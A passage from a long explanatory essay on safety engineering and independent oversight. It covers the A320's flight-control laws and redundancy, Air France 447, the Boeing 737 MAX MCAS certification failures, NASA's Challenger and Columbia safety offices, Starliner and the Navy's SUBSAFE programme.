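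The standard requires some separation between the people who write software and the people who verify it. By Rapita Systems' count, builders must meet 33 of the 71 objectives at Level A "with independence", but only 5 of the 26 at Level D. (Other published counts are slightly lower.) For verification, independence means that the checker did not produce the work. The two people can sit next to each other and report to the same manager. Quality-assurance staff also need the authority to make sure the problems they find are fixed. EASA also requires aircraft design companies to have people who independently check the evidence that the design meets the rules.

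These checkers can all work for the builder, so its budget and schedule can affect their work. British rules for bridges are stricter and require a different company to check the most complex designs. In aviation, the regulator provides the outside scrutiny. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, a central question was how much of that work the FAA had left to Boeing.

### The A320's computers and control laws

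The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. Two of its seven flight-control computers mainly control the elevators and ailerons (movable surfaces near the wingtips that roll the aircraft), three control the spoilers and can take over parts of the first pair's job, and two help with the rudder.

Airbus had different teams design the elevator-aileron computers and the spoiler-elevator computers, using processors from different manufacturers, so that a single mistake would not disable all five computers at once. Each computer has two halves, one that works out a command and one that does the same calculation with a different program. If the halves disagree by too much, the computer stops controlling its surfaces and another takes over. The design uses four programs, although one could in principle have done the job.

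Each computer is fail-safe, meaning it stops sending commands when it has a fault. That is harmless only because the controls as a whole are fail-operational. If the last working computer also stopped, the crew could move only the tailplane and the rudder, which have mechanical controls.

The computers follow sets of rules called control laws. Under normal law, moving the stick back or forward sets how sharply the flight path curves up or down, and the computers work out how far to move the elevators. They also block commands that would take the aircraft outside certain limits. Airbus calls these safeguards protections, and the most important one prevents stalling. A wing stalls when the angle at which it meets the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep for the air to flow smoothly over it, and it loses much of its lift. If a pilot pulls the stick all the way back under normal law,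 the computers let the angle of attack get close to the steepest at which the wing still works well, but no steeper.

When too many parts fail, or the computers can't rely on their input data, the aircraft switches to alternate law and then, if necessary, to direct law. An A320 in alternate law also switches to direct law when the crew lower the landing gear.

| Law | What the stick does | Protections |
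|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the curve of the flight path and the rate of roll | Limits on g-force, pitch, bank, angle of attack and high speed |
| Alternate | Sets the curve of the flight path, but moves the roll surfaces directly | The g-force limit remains. The pitch and bank limits go. The computers only nudge the nose away from a stall or overspeed, and the pilot can override them. After some failures the nudges go too |
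| Direct | Moves all the surfaces in proportion to the stick | None, though stall and overspeed warnings remain |
| Mechanical backup | Nothing. The crew use a trim wheel for pitch and pedals for the rudder | None |

This is a good example of graceful degradation. An aircraft in direct law handles roughly like an older airliner, and pilots flew those safely for decades. But at each step the crew gets less help from the aircraft, usually just after something has gone wrong.

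### How much redundancy is worth

Suppose an aircraft has three control channels, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²

which is a thousand times better than the target. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables all three. The chance of losing everything in an hour becomes about

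0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

which is a million times worse than the first answer and a thousand times worse than the target. A fourth channel would hardly help. It would reduce the independent part to 10⁻¹⁶, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁶. To reach one in a billion with these channels, the engineers would have to get the shared causes down to 1 failure in 100,000. They could hardly measure so small a share directly, since they would have to see about 100,000 failures to expect a single example.

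Shared causes can be mundane. McCormick and colleagues describe an airliner with four generator control units installed close together below a galley, where an overflowing sink ruined all four. They also mention hydraulic systems that a single engine failure can disable together. This happened to a DC-10 over Iowa in 1989, when its tail engine broke apart and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems.

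The FAA tells builders to look for such causes by examining each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, considering outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, and asking whether a mistake in design or maintenance could affect several supposedly independent parts. If builders can't show that a set of failures is independent, they must count the whole set as one failure, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. This rule is sensible because it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to multiply the probabilities.

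Using different software in each channel helps less than it would if the programs failed independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately from the same specification. Most versions failed very rarely, but at least two failed together in more than 1,200 of a million tests, far more than chance would explain. The students had tended to make mistakes in the same difficult parts of the program. McCormick and colleagues add that the mechanism that compares the channels and chooses between them can contain an error that makes them all fail. Airbus's four programs are probably much better than four copies of one, but nobody can say that they are as good as four programs that fail independently.

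Using different kinds of computers also does not help when they all rely on the same measurements. The FAA's examples of common causes of failure include sensors that feed several systems.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The A330's control laws are much the same as those of the smaller A320, though its computers are different. The aircraft measured its airspeed with three forward-facing tubes called pitot probes. All three were of the same design, and ice crystals blocked them at about the same time.

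The measured airspeeds fell suddenly and no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected and the controls switched from normal to alternate law, as Airbus had designed them to do. The computers no longer had a reliable airspeed, and protections that act on a false speed can be dangerous.

If the crew had kept the pitch and engine power steady, the aircraft would probably have stayed near its altitude until the ice cleared, and the speed readings became valid again within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled back on the stick. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. Under normal law the computers would have prevented the stall, but under this form of alternate law they only gave a warning. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half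 after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three worked out what was happening, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the speed readings first became invalid, killing everyone on board.

Two other design features may have made things worse. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. While he was pulling back, the automatic trim gradually moved the whole tailplane towards a nose-up position and left it there. EASA now requires flight controls not to hinder recovery from any attitude that operating or environmental conditions could produce.

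France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speeds there. This points to a gap in the safety calculation as well as in the training, because a builder rates the severity of a failure condition partly by judging whether the crew can cope with it. If a trained crew will hold the aircraft level for a minute, losing all the speed readings to blocked probes is a major condition at worst, which is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 hours, but the same failure is catastrophic if the crew lose control.

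Yet the FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of a crew error. In its guidance, it asks builders to check, with pilots and human-factors specialists, that the crew will recognise the problem and can reasonably be expected to deal with it. If the signs of the problem are clear enough and the workload isn't excessive, builders may count the crew's response as successful in their analysis.

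Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft loses all its speed readings once in 100,000 hours, and that one crew in a thousand then loses control. That gives one crash in 100 million hours, ten times the limit for a catastrophic condition. To meet the limit, no more than one crew in 10,000 could lose control. An analysis that assumes every crew keeps control leaves out the failure rate that determines whether the aircraft meets the limit.

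The FAA's position is still defensible, since a made-up probability for human error might mislead engineers more than having none. Crews also save aircraft when the design fails. After losing all hydraulics, the pilots of the DC-10 over Iowa steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. Other crews had dealt with iced-up probes before 2009 without losing control. But a designer can't treat pilots as another independent channel in a fault tree, because the failure that forces them to take over often disables their instruments too, and a very reliable autopilot leaves them with little practice.

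The FAA has since asked for fuller documentation of how quickly aircraft manufacturers expect pilots to respond to failures, as Congress required in a law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. EASA chose a more traditional remedy for the blocked probes later in 2009, when it required airlines whose A330s had probes from the same manufacturer to fit another company's in at least two of the three positions.

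### What can be separated from the flying

The A320's protections are less separable from the rest of its design than they look. The aircraft can fly without them, but they use the same sensors, computers and control surfaces as the rest of the control system, and they also make the aircraft more capable. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and climb about as steeply as the wing allows, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall.

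These protections can also cause the kind of accident they are supposed to prevent. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320, froze in position during the climb. The computers accepted the two readings that agreed and rejected the correct one. The stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control. They had to keep pulling back on the stick until they switched off part of the air-data system, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection.

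The Lufthansa crew made their aircraft safe by putting it into alternate law, but the Air France crew stalled theirs after it had gone into that mode. So neither normal nor alternate law is safe in all conditions. To decide when the computers should stop relying on their sensors, and what they should do next, a designer has to understand how the aircraft flies, which sensor errors are likely and how a startled pilot will react. A safety team could not design these rules separately and add them to a finished control system.

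The monitoring half of each computer is easier to identify as safety engineering, because it catches the other half's mistakes and adds nothing to how the aircraft handles. Spare computers are a mixed case. Regulators let airlines fly with certain equipment out of order, so a spare can prevent a cancellation as well as a crash.

Much of the design assessment can be separated too. Someone other than the programmer can test the code, and someone other than the designer can ask whether three sensors might freeze together. These people still need to know a lot about the aircraft, and the FAA wants all the relevant engineering departments to help identify the hazards. But a second person looking for a common cause of failure doesn't have to make the aircraft fly any better, and may be more willing than its designer to believe that three identical sensors could fail at once.

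## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety assessment by the builder

The people who review an aircraft's safety often work for the company that is building it. This arrangement failed on the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and two of them crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor caused software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing engineers had designed MCAS and assessed its hazards, and the FAA had delegated the approval of safety documents about it to other Boeing employees.

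### What MCAS was for

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that dates from the 1960s. Its engines are larger than the previous model's and sit further forward. When the nose was already high, they tended to lift it further, which made the control column feel too light. To prevent accidental stalls, aviation rules require aircraft to be designed so that the pilot must pull harder as a stall approaches. Boeing therefore added MCAS, flight computer software that tilted the tailplane whenever the angle of attack became too steep. This pushed the nose down, so the pilot had to pull harder to keep it up. MCAS was a safety component in the second sense of "separate", because Boeing added it to an airframe that might not have met a safety rule without it.

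At first Boeing intended MCAS only for high-speed manoeuvres such as the wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn that test pilots fly but airline pilots almost never do. MCAS then acted only if the angle of attack and the g-force were both high, and it could move the tailplane by no more than 0.6 degrees. This history comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

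Then flight tests showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Slower air pushes less on the tailplane, so it has to move further for the same effect, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. An aircraft can stall at low speed without any unusual g-force, so the engineers also dropped the g-force condition. The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time, and a false reading from that sensor could now activate it.

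Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker derived from the Boeing 767 already had a version of it. But the tanker's version compared two sensors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the differences between the two versions were important enough that Boeing should have told the FAA that MCAS was new.

### An assessment of an earlier design

Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as hazardous at worst, one class below catastrophic. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the FAA's rule on single failures would have prohibited relying on one sensor.

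To meet the limit for a hazardous condition, once in 10 million flight hours, Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a 1 in 1,000 probability that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly) at the time. With that credit, a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

In a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day, a failure at that rate would occur about every three days. The reviewers said this was not a standard way to show compliance. The approach makes some sense if a false activation is dangerous only in a steep, fast turn, but it makes no sense if a false activation is also dangerous just after take-off, because every flight goes through that phase.

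The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise a false activation within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the tailplane at 0.27 degrees per second, so the tailplane would have moved only about 1.1 degrees by the time they responded, which Boeing thought they could easily correct. If nobody intervened, it would move the full 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

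Boeing had taken these times from FAA guidance, but the reviewers could find no studies supporting that guidance. A NASA study had found that active airline pilots needed substantially longer to respond, even to events they expected. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

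Boeing revised the software requirements for MCAS several times, but its system safety assessment covered Revision C, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values during flight testing, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that the low-speed change therefore didn't require a new assessment.

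Two other arguments helped keep the old analysis in place. Boeing reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would put the tailplane back after each. If they didn't, the movements would add up. Boeing's analysis of how failures could combine across the whole aircraft considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one fails completely and the other gives false readings. Because Boeing already rated that case as catastrophic, it saw no need to repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis therefore did not show that MCAS made the failure of a single sensor more severe, although such a failure was much more likely than the worst case.

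### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, MCAS activated when it should not have on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, after a mechanic had replaced one of the aircraft's sensors with a refurbished one. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, realised what was wrong and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the tailplane. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

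The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they tried to hold it up and deal with other warnings. Thirteen minutes after take-off the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway tailplane. On 10 March 2019 the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings shortly after the aircraft left Addis Ababa. The crew did switch off the electric power, but they couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the tailplane, and they turned the power back on. MCAS pushed the nose down for the fourth time, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that the wheel takes more force to turn as the aircraft goes faster and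 further out of trim. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce this force.

Lion Air's maintenance deserved some of the blame that commentators placed on the airlines and their pilots, but a designer has to expect angle-of-attack sensors to fail. The crews also had to diagnose a system that their manuals hadn't described before the first crash.

### Boeing employees who represent the FAA

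The FAA could not check every part of an airliner itself. It has roughly 400 certification engineers, and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA lets a unit of Boeing employees carry out tests and approve documents on its behalf. They legally represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them.

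When the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined this unit, it had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers, and could assign two technical staff to each of Boeing's airliner programmes. For the MAX, the FAA initially delegated the acceptance of about 40 percent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as the project went on. It at first kept responsibility for accepting the MCAS safety documents, but later delegated that too.

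The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work, and procedures that discouraged contact with the FAA. An employee with a concern had to try to resolve it within the unit first, and anyone who talked to the FAA had to submit a summary of the conversation. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who replied, 39 percent had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

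Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. Airlines save money if pilots of the older 737 can move to the MAX after a computer course, without simulator training. Boeing made this a selling point, and agreed in 2011 to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if regulators required simulator training. Regulators were more likely to require that training the more the MAX appeared to differ from the older 737.

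During certification, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft operating manual for crews, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of it. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the FAA to agree to the removal in March 2016, apparently without knowing that MCAS would now work at low speeds. He found out that November, when he saw it happen in a simulator, and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The chief technical pilot was the only person prosecutors charged, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

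The House Transportation Committee blamed both Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its factual account of MCAS largely matches that of the international review, whose members were not on either party's staff. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, which the committee took as proof that the regulations were inadequate.

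### What changed

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The FAA (2022) lists three main problems with the original MCAS: its reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the tailplane. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and can't move the tailplane further than a pilot can counteract with the control column. Pilots now have to train for the MAX in a simulator.

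In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf. Builders also now have to do more to document safety assessments and evaluate human factors, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). According to a Senate Commerce Committee statement, the law also required the FAA to set a standard for manufacturers' safety management systems, which are company-wide routines for finding hazards, acting on them and checking whether the action worked. Boeing already had a voluntary system.

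The law also ordered an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. Koenig (2024) describes the main conclusions of the panel's February 2024 report. The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other workers, and employees who check aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. By then, Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which gave managers fewer chances to interfere. But according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. The panel also criticised Boeing for giving too little weight to human factors and pilots' views. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*,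 2024).

Seven weeks before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Workers had removed its bolts to repair damage to a fuselage section from a supplier, and nobody put them back. The FAA capped production of the MAX. Fortune (2025) reports that the agency also sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off an aircraft the member had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

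Even so, the FAA has gradually returned work to Boeing. It had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates in alternate weeks, with the FAA issuing them in the others. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) let Boeing issue them for all new aircraft of both types, because it had found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own.

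This comparison is better evidence than the FAA has sometimes used. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that when the FAA tried to restore Boeing's authority in 2023, it had no objective criteria and relied on only three inspections for the 787, according to View from the Wing. The comparison is still limited evidence because Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was checking their results against its own. More importantly, an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design. A perfect inspection of the two aircraft that crashed would not have revealed the problem with MCAS, because the flaw was part of that design.

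The MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026, is a better test of the reforms to design approval. It is the first airliner certified fully under the 2020 law, according to CAPA – Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), and the FAA required an improved angle-of-attack system before approval. Airlines haven't flown it yet, so nobody can say how well the new process worked. The FAA also checks production directly, and Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line.

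### Too little independence, or too little integration?

At Boeing, the team that designed each system also assessed its safety. In principle, this is close to what people who use the bridge comparison recommend. Two plausible explanations of why it went wrong suggest different remedies.

One explanation is that the assessors were not independent enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether Boeing had an independent group coordinating its safety analyses. It recommended that the FAA encourage builders to have one, with the authority to influence the design. The pressure on the delegated unit, the financial stakes in the training decision, and the fact that some people at Boeing saw the danger also support this explanation. In December 2015 an engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor, yet the MAX entered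 service with that weakness. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

The other account is that safety work was not integrated enough with design. The assessment stopped at Revision C while the designers went on to Revision E. The reviewers had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to record an existing design rather than to shape it. They also found the description of MCAS scattered across many documents. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but Boeing had given the information in pieces to groups that didn't talk to each other. The House Transportation Committee concluded that even the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and the chief technical pilot didn't learn what it did at low speed until months after Boeing had extended it.

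The second account explains the immediate mistake better. An independent engineer who received only the Revision C documents would have assessed a weaker system than the one that was going to fly. The FAA was outside Boeing and had the legal power to refuse approval, but this was of little use while it didn't know how MCAS had changed. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA knew more, and its own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix MCAS. It still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A supporter of the first account would reply that this only shows how dependent on Boeing the FAA had become.

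Poor integration explains only part of the failure. Boeing deliberately took MCAS out of the manual, which kept information from the people who might have demanded more training. An assessor inside the design team might have known about every revision and still had good reason to keep quiet. The later production problems show both kinds of failure. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) attributes the missing door bolts to knowledge lost between a supplier and Boeing, which is a failure of integration, but the employee who was pressured to sign off a non-compliant aircraft already knew what was wrong with it.

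The two remedies are compatible, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended both. It wanted builders to tie safety analysis closely to development, so that each design change led to a new analysis, and to make the people responsible for that analysis independent of the design organisation. Engineers who didn't answer to the MAX programme would then have seen the low-speed values for MCAS when they were added, while Boeing still had time to connect the system to the second sensor.

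## NASA's shuttle, the Navy's submarines and the power of a safety office

Boeing left the assessment of MCAS to the team that designed it. NASA's shuttle programme formally had separate safety offices, at headquarters and at each centre that ran human spaceflight, which Congress had demanded after the Apollo fire of 1967. NASA still lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard, and after both accidents investigators found that the safety offices had been too weak to help. The US Navy also has a separate safety office for its submarines, and its record is much better. Having a separate office evidently matters less than whether its staff have the knowledge to find problems and the authority to stop work.

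### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Each joint relied on two rubber O-rings, which sealed poorly in the cold. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center the night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching, but their managers overruled them.

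Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference, and no safety representative sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. It titled one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program".

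NASA had few safety staff to invite. Its chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, together about a third of a full-time job. NASA had declared the shuttle operational in 1982, after four test flights, and apparently assumed that routine flights would need less checking. The safety staff at Marshall shrank while the number of flights grew.

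Those who remained often worked for the people they were checking. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to supervisors whose job was to get shuttles ready for launch.

The commission thought a properly working safety office could have prevented the accident using records NASA already had. On the first nine flights, engineers found only one case of gas damaging or getting past an O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, this happened on more than half of the flights. Nobody analysed the trend, although Marshall's head of quality assurance said afterwards that the data "just jumps off the page".

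One likely cause of the damage was a safety check. Technicians pressurized the joint to test whether the rings were sealing, and NASA had doubled the test pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The higher pressure sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings from the burning fuel. At a review in 1985, the head of NASA's spaceflight office was told that raising the pressure would reduce the damage.

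A more independent safety office wouldn't have fixed everything. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring Marshall to report flight-safety problems to the shuttle's managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's own director of safety submitted that change, and later said he had been trying to streamline the system. The engineers who knew most about the O-rings did object the night before the launch. To make a difference, a safety engineer on the call would have needed either the authority to stop the launch or enough knowledge of the joint to support them.

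### Columbia

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report to NASA's administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up an office within weeks, but gave it control mainly over policy. Safety staff at the centres still got most of their money from the programmes they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called for central funding, but NASA didn't adopt it.

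On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up over Texas. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the board, told Congress that the safety organisation was "on paper, perfect" but had little behind it (Los Angeles Times, 2003).

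Programmes "bought" safety services from the centres, so a programme's budget determined how much safety work it got. One official at Johnson represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters at important points in the safety process. Before each launch, this person led a safety review for headquarters while also advising the programme manager on safety. The board pointed out that the official was being asked to assess their own activities independently.

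Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analyses. They could either approve the engineers' work without really checking it or argue in meetings against people who nearly always had more information. The shuttle had 4,222 listed items whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Since 2001, NASA had not required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole. Boeing analysed the subsystems one at a time, a method poorly suited to hazards that involve several subsystems, such as part of the tank hitting the wing. An older hazard report did cover debris strikes, but the board found it useless for making decisions.

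During Columbia's flight, engineers estimated the damage with a mathematical model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed for, and the engineers who ran it were new to the job. Safety staff provided no extra scrutiny. The engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but the programme's managers refused. In the board's view, the managers demanded proof that the shuttle was in danger when they should have demanded proof that it was safe.

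Unlike in 1986, safety staff were present this time, both in the group assessing the debris and on the team managing the mission, but they said very little. The board blamed their dependence on the programme for money and expertise. It also found that system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the design.

### Who owns the requirements?

The board's main remedy was a technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The journalist Graham Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme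 should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct control over all shuttle safety staff.

An ordinary safety office has to object to stop a launch that breaks the rules, while a technical authority can stop it by not granting a waiver. Suppose the rules say that no debris may hit the shuttle's heat shield, and foam keeps hitting it. If the programme can waive its own rules, the next launch goes ahead unless a safety engineer objects strongly enough. If only the technical authority can waive them, the launch waits until someone persuades the authority to do so.

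The board based this proposal partly on the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Under this system, 2.9 percent of uncrewed launches failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The board credited the checking with a significant reduction in engineering errors. Differences in the rockets, and in how much customers would pay to avoid a failure, may also explain some of the gap.

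NASA began to respond before the board published its report. The record of a House of Representatives hearing lists a plan for a new NASA Engineering and Safety Center dated 15 August 2003, eleven days before the report came out. The centre's engineers do their own tests and analyses for programmes across the agency, which addresses the lack of technical skill. NASA was slower to give up control of the requirements. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports that a lawmaker at a hearing that October complained that NASA's first ideas for reorganising fell well short of what was needed.

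NASA appointed technical authorities before shuttle flights resumed in 2005 and rearranged them soon afterwards. Its programmes now have separate authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, which the programmes don't fund. A manager who wants an exception to a requirement needs the relevant authority's agreement, and people who disagree can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. NASA delegates much of this authority through the directors of its centres, who also want programmes to bring work to their centres, so the separation is less complete than the board proposed.

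The new arrangement was soon tested. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could take shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and landed safely. Griffin at least knew what risk he was accepting and who disagreed with him, though one safe flight doesn't show that he was right.

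### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner is a more recent and less encouraging case. NASA wanted the capsule as a second way of carrying astronauts to the space station, alongside SpaceX's. On its first flight with a crew, in June 2024, several thrusters failed on the way to the station, and the capsule lost the ability to manoeuvre as it approached. The crew regained control and docked. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and its two astronauts, who had expected to be away for about a week, came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

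In February 2026, NASA published the findings of independent investigators, who blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing, poor leadership and a breakdown in culture. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency had let its goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions. In Aerospace America's summary of the finding, this goal at times overrode concerns about technical problems. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), Isaacman warned that such failures could erode the agency's safety culture.

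NASA also reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category and the same one as Challenger and Columbia, even though nobody was hurt. The reclassification took 20 months. The Columbia board had wanted someone outside the programme to decide what counts as an anomaly. Managers who need their capsule certified have an obvious reason to call a bad flight a successful test. Grush, Johnsson and Pashankar (2026) report that the investigation produced 61 recommendations, and that NASA won't put a crew on Starliner until the technical problems are solved.

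NASA's handling of Starliner suggests that technical authorities may do some good. Boeing was confident that the spacecraft could bring its crew home, but NASA decided not to risk it. In 2003, by contrast, mission managers didn't even want a photograph of Columbia's wing. But technical authorities were supposed to stop a programme's goals from shaping engineering decisions, and according to Isaacman, those goals were still shaping decisions two decades after Columbia, most of all during the Starliner mission and just after it.

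### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The Columbia board thought that NASA should learn from the Navy, which had set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, after losing the nuclear submarine USS Thresher. The Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. In this account, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks to bring the submarine up.

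Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only where this wouldn't delay the submarine. They found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the 3,000 would have been substandard, but the Navy let the submarine sail.

The Navy started SUBSAFE less than two months later. Its only purposes are to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan, who was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, said mission success was only a side benefit. Because the scope is narrow, the Navy can define which parts of the submarine the programme covers and refuse most requests for exceptions.

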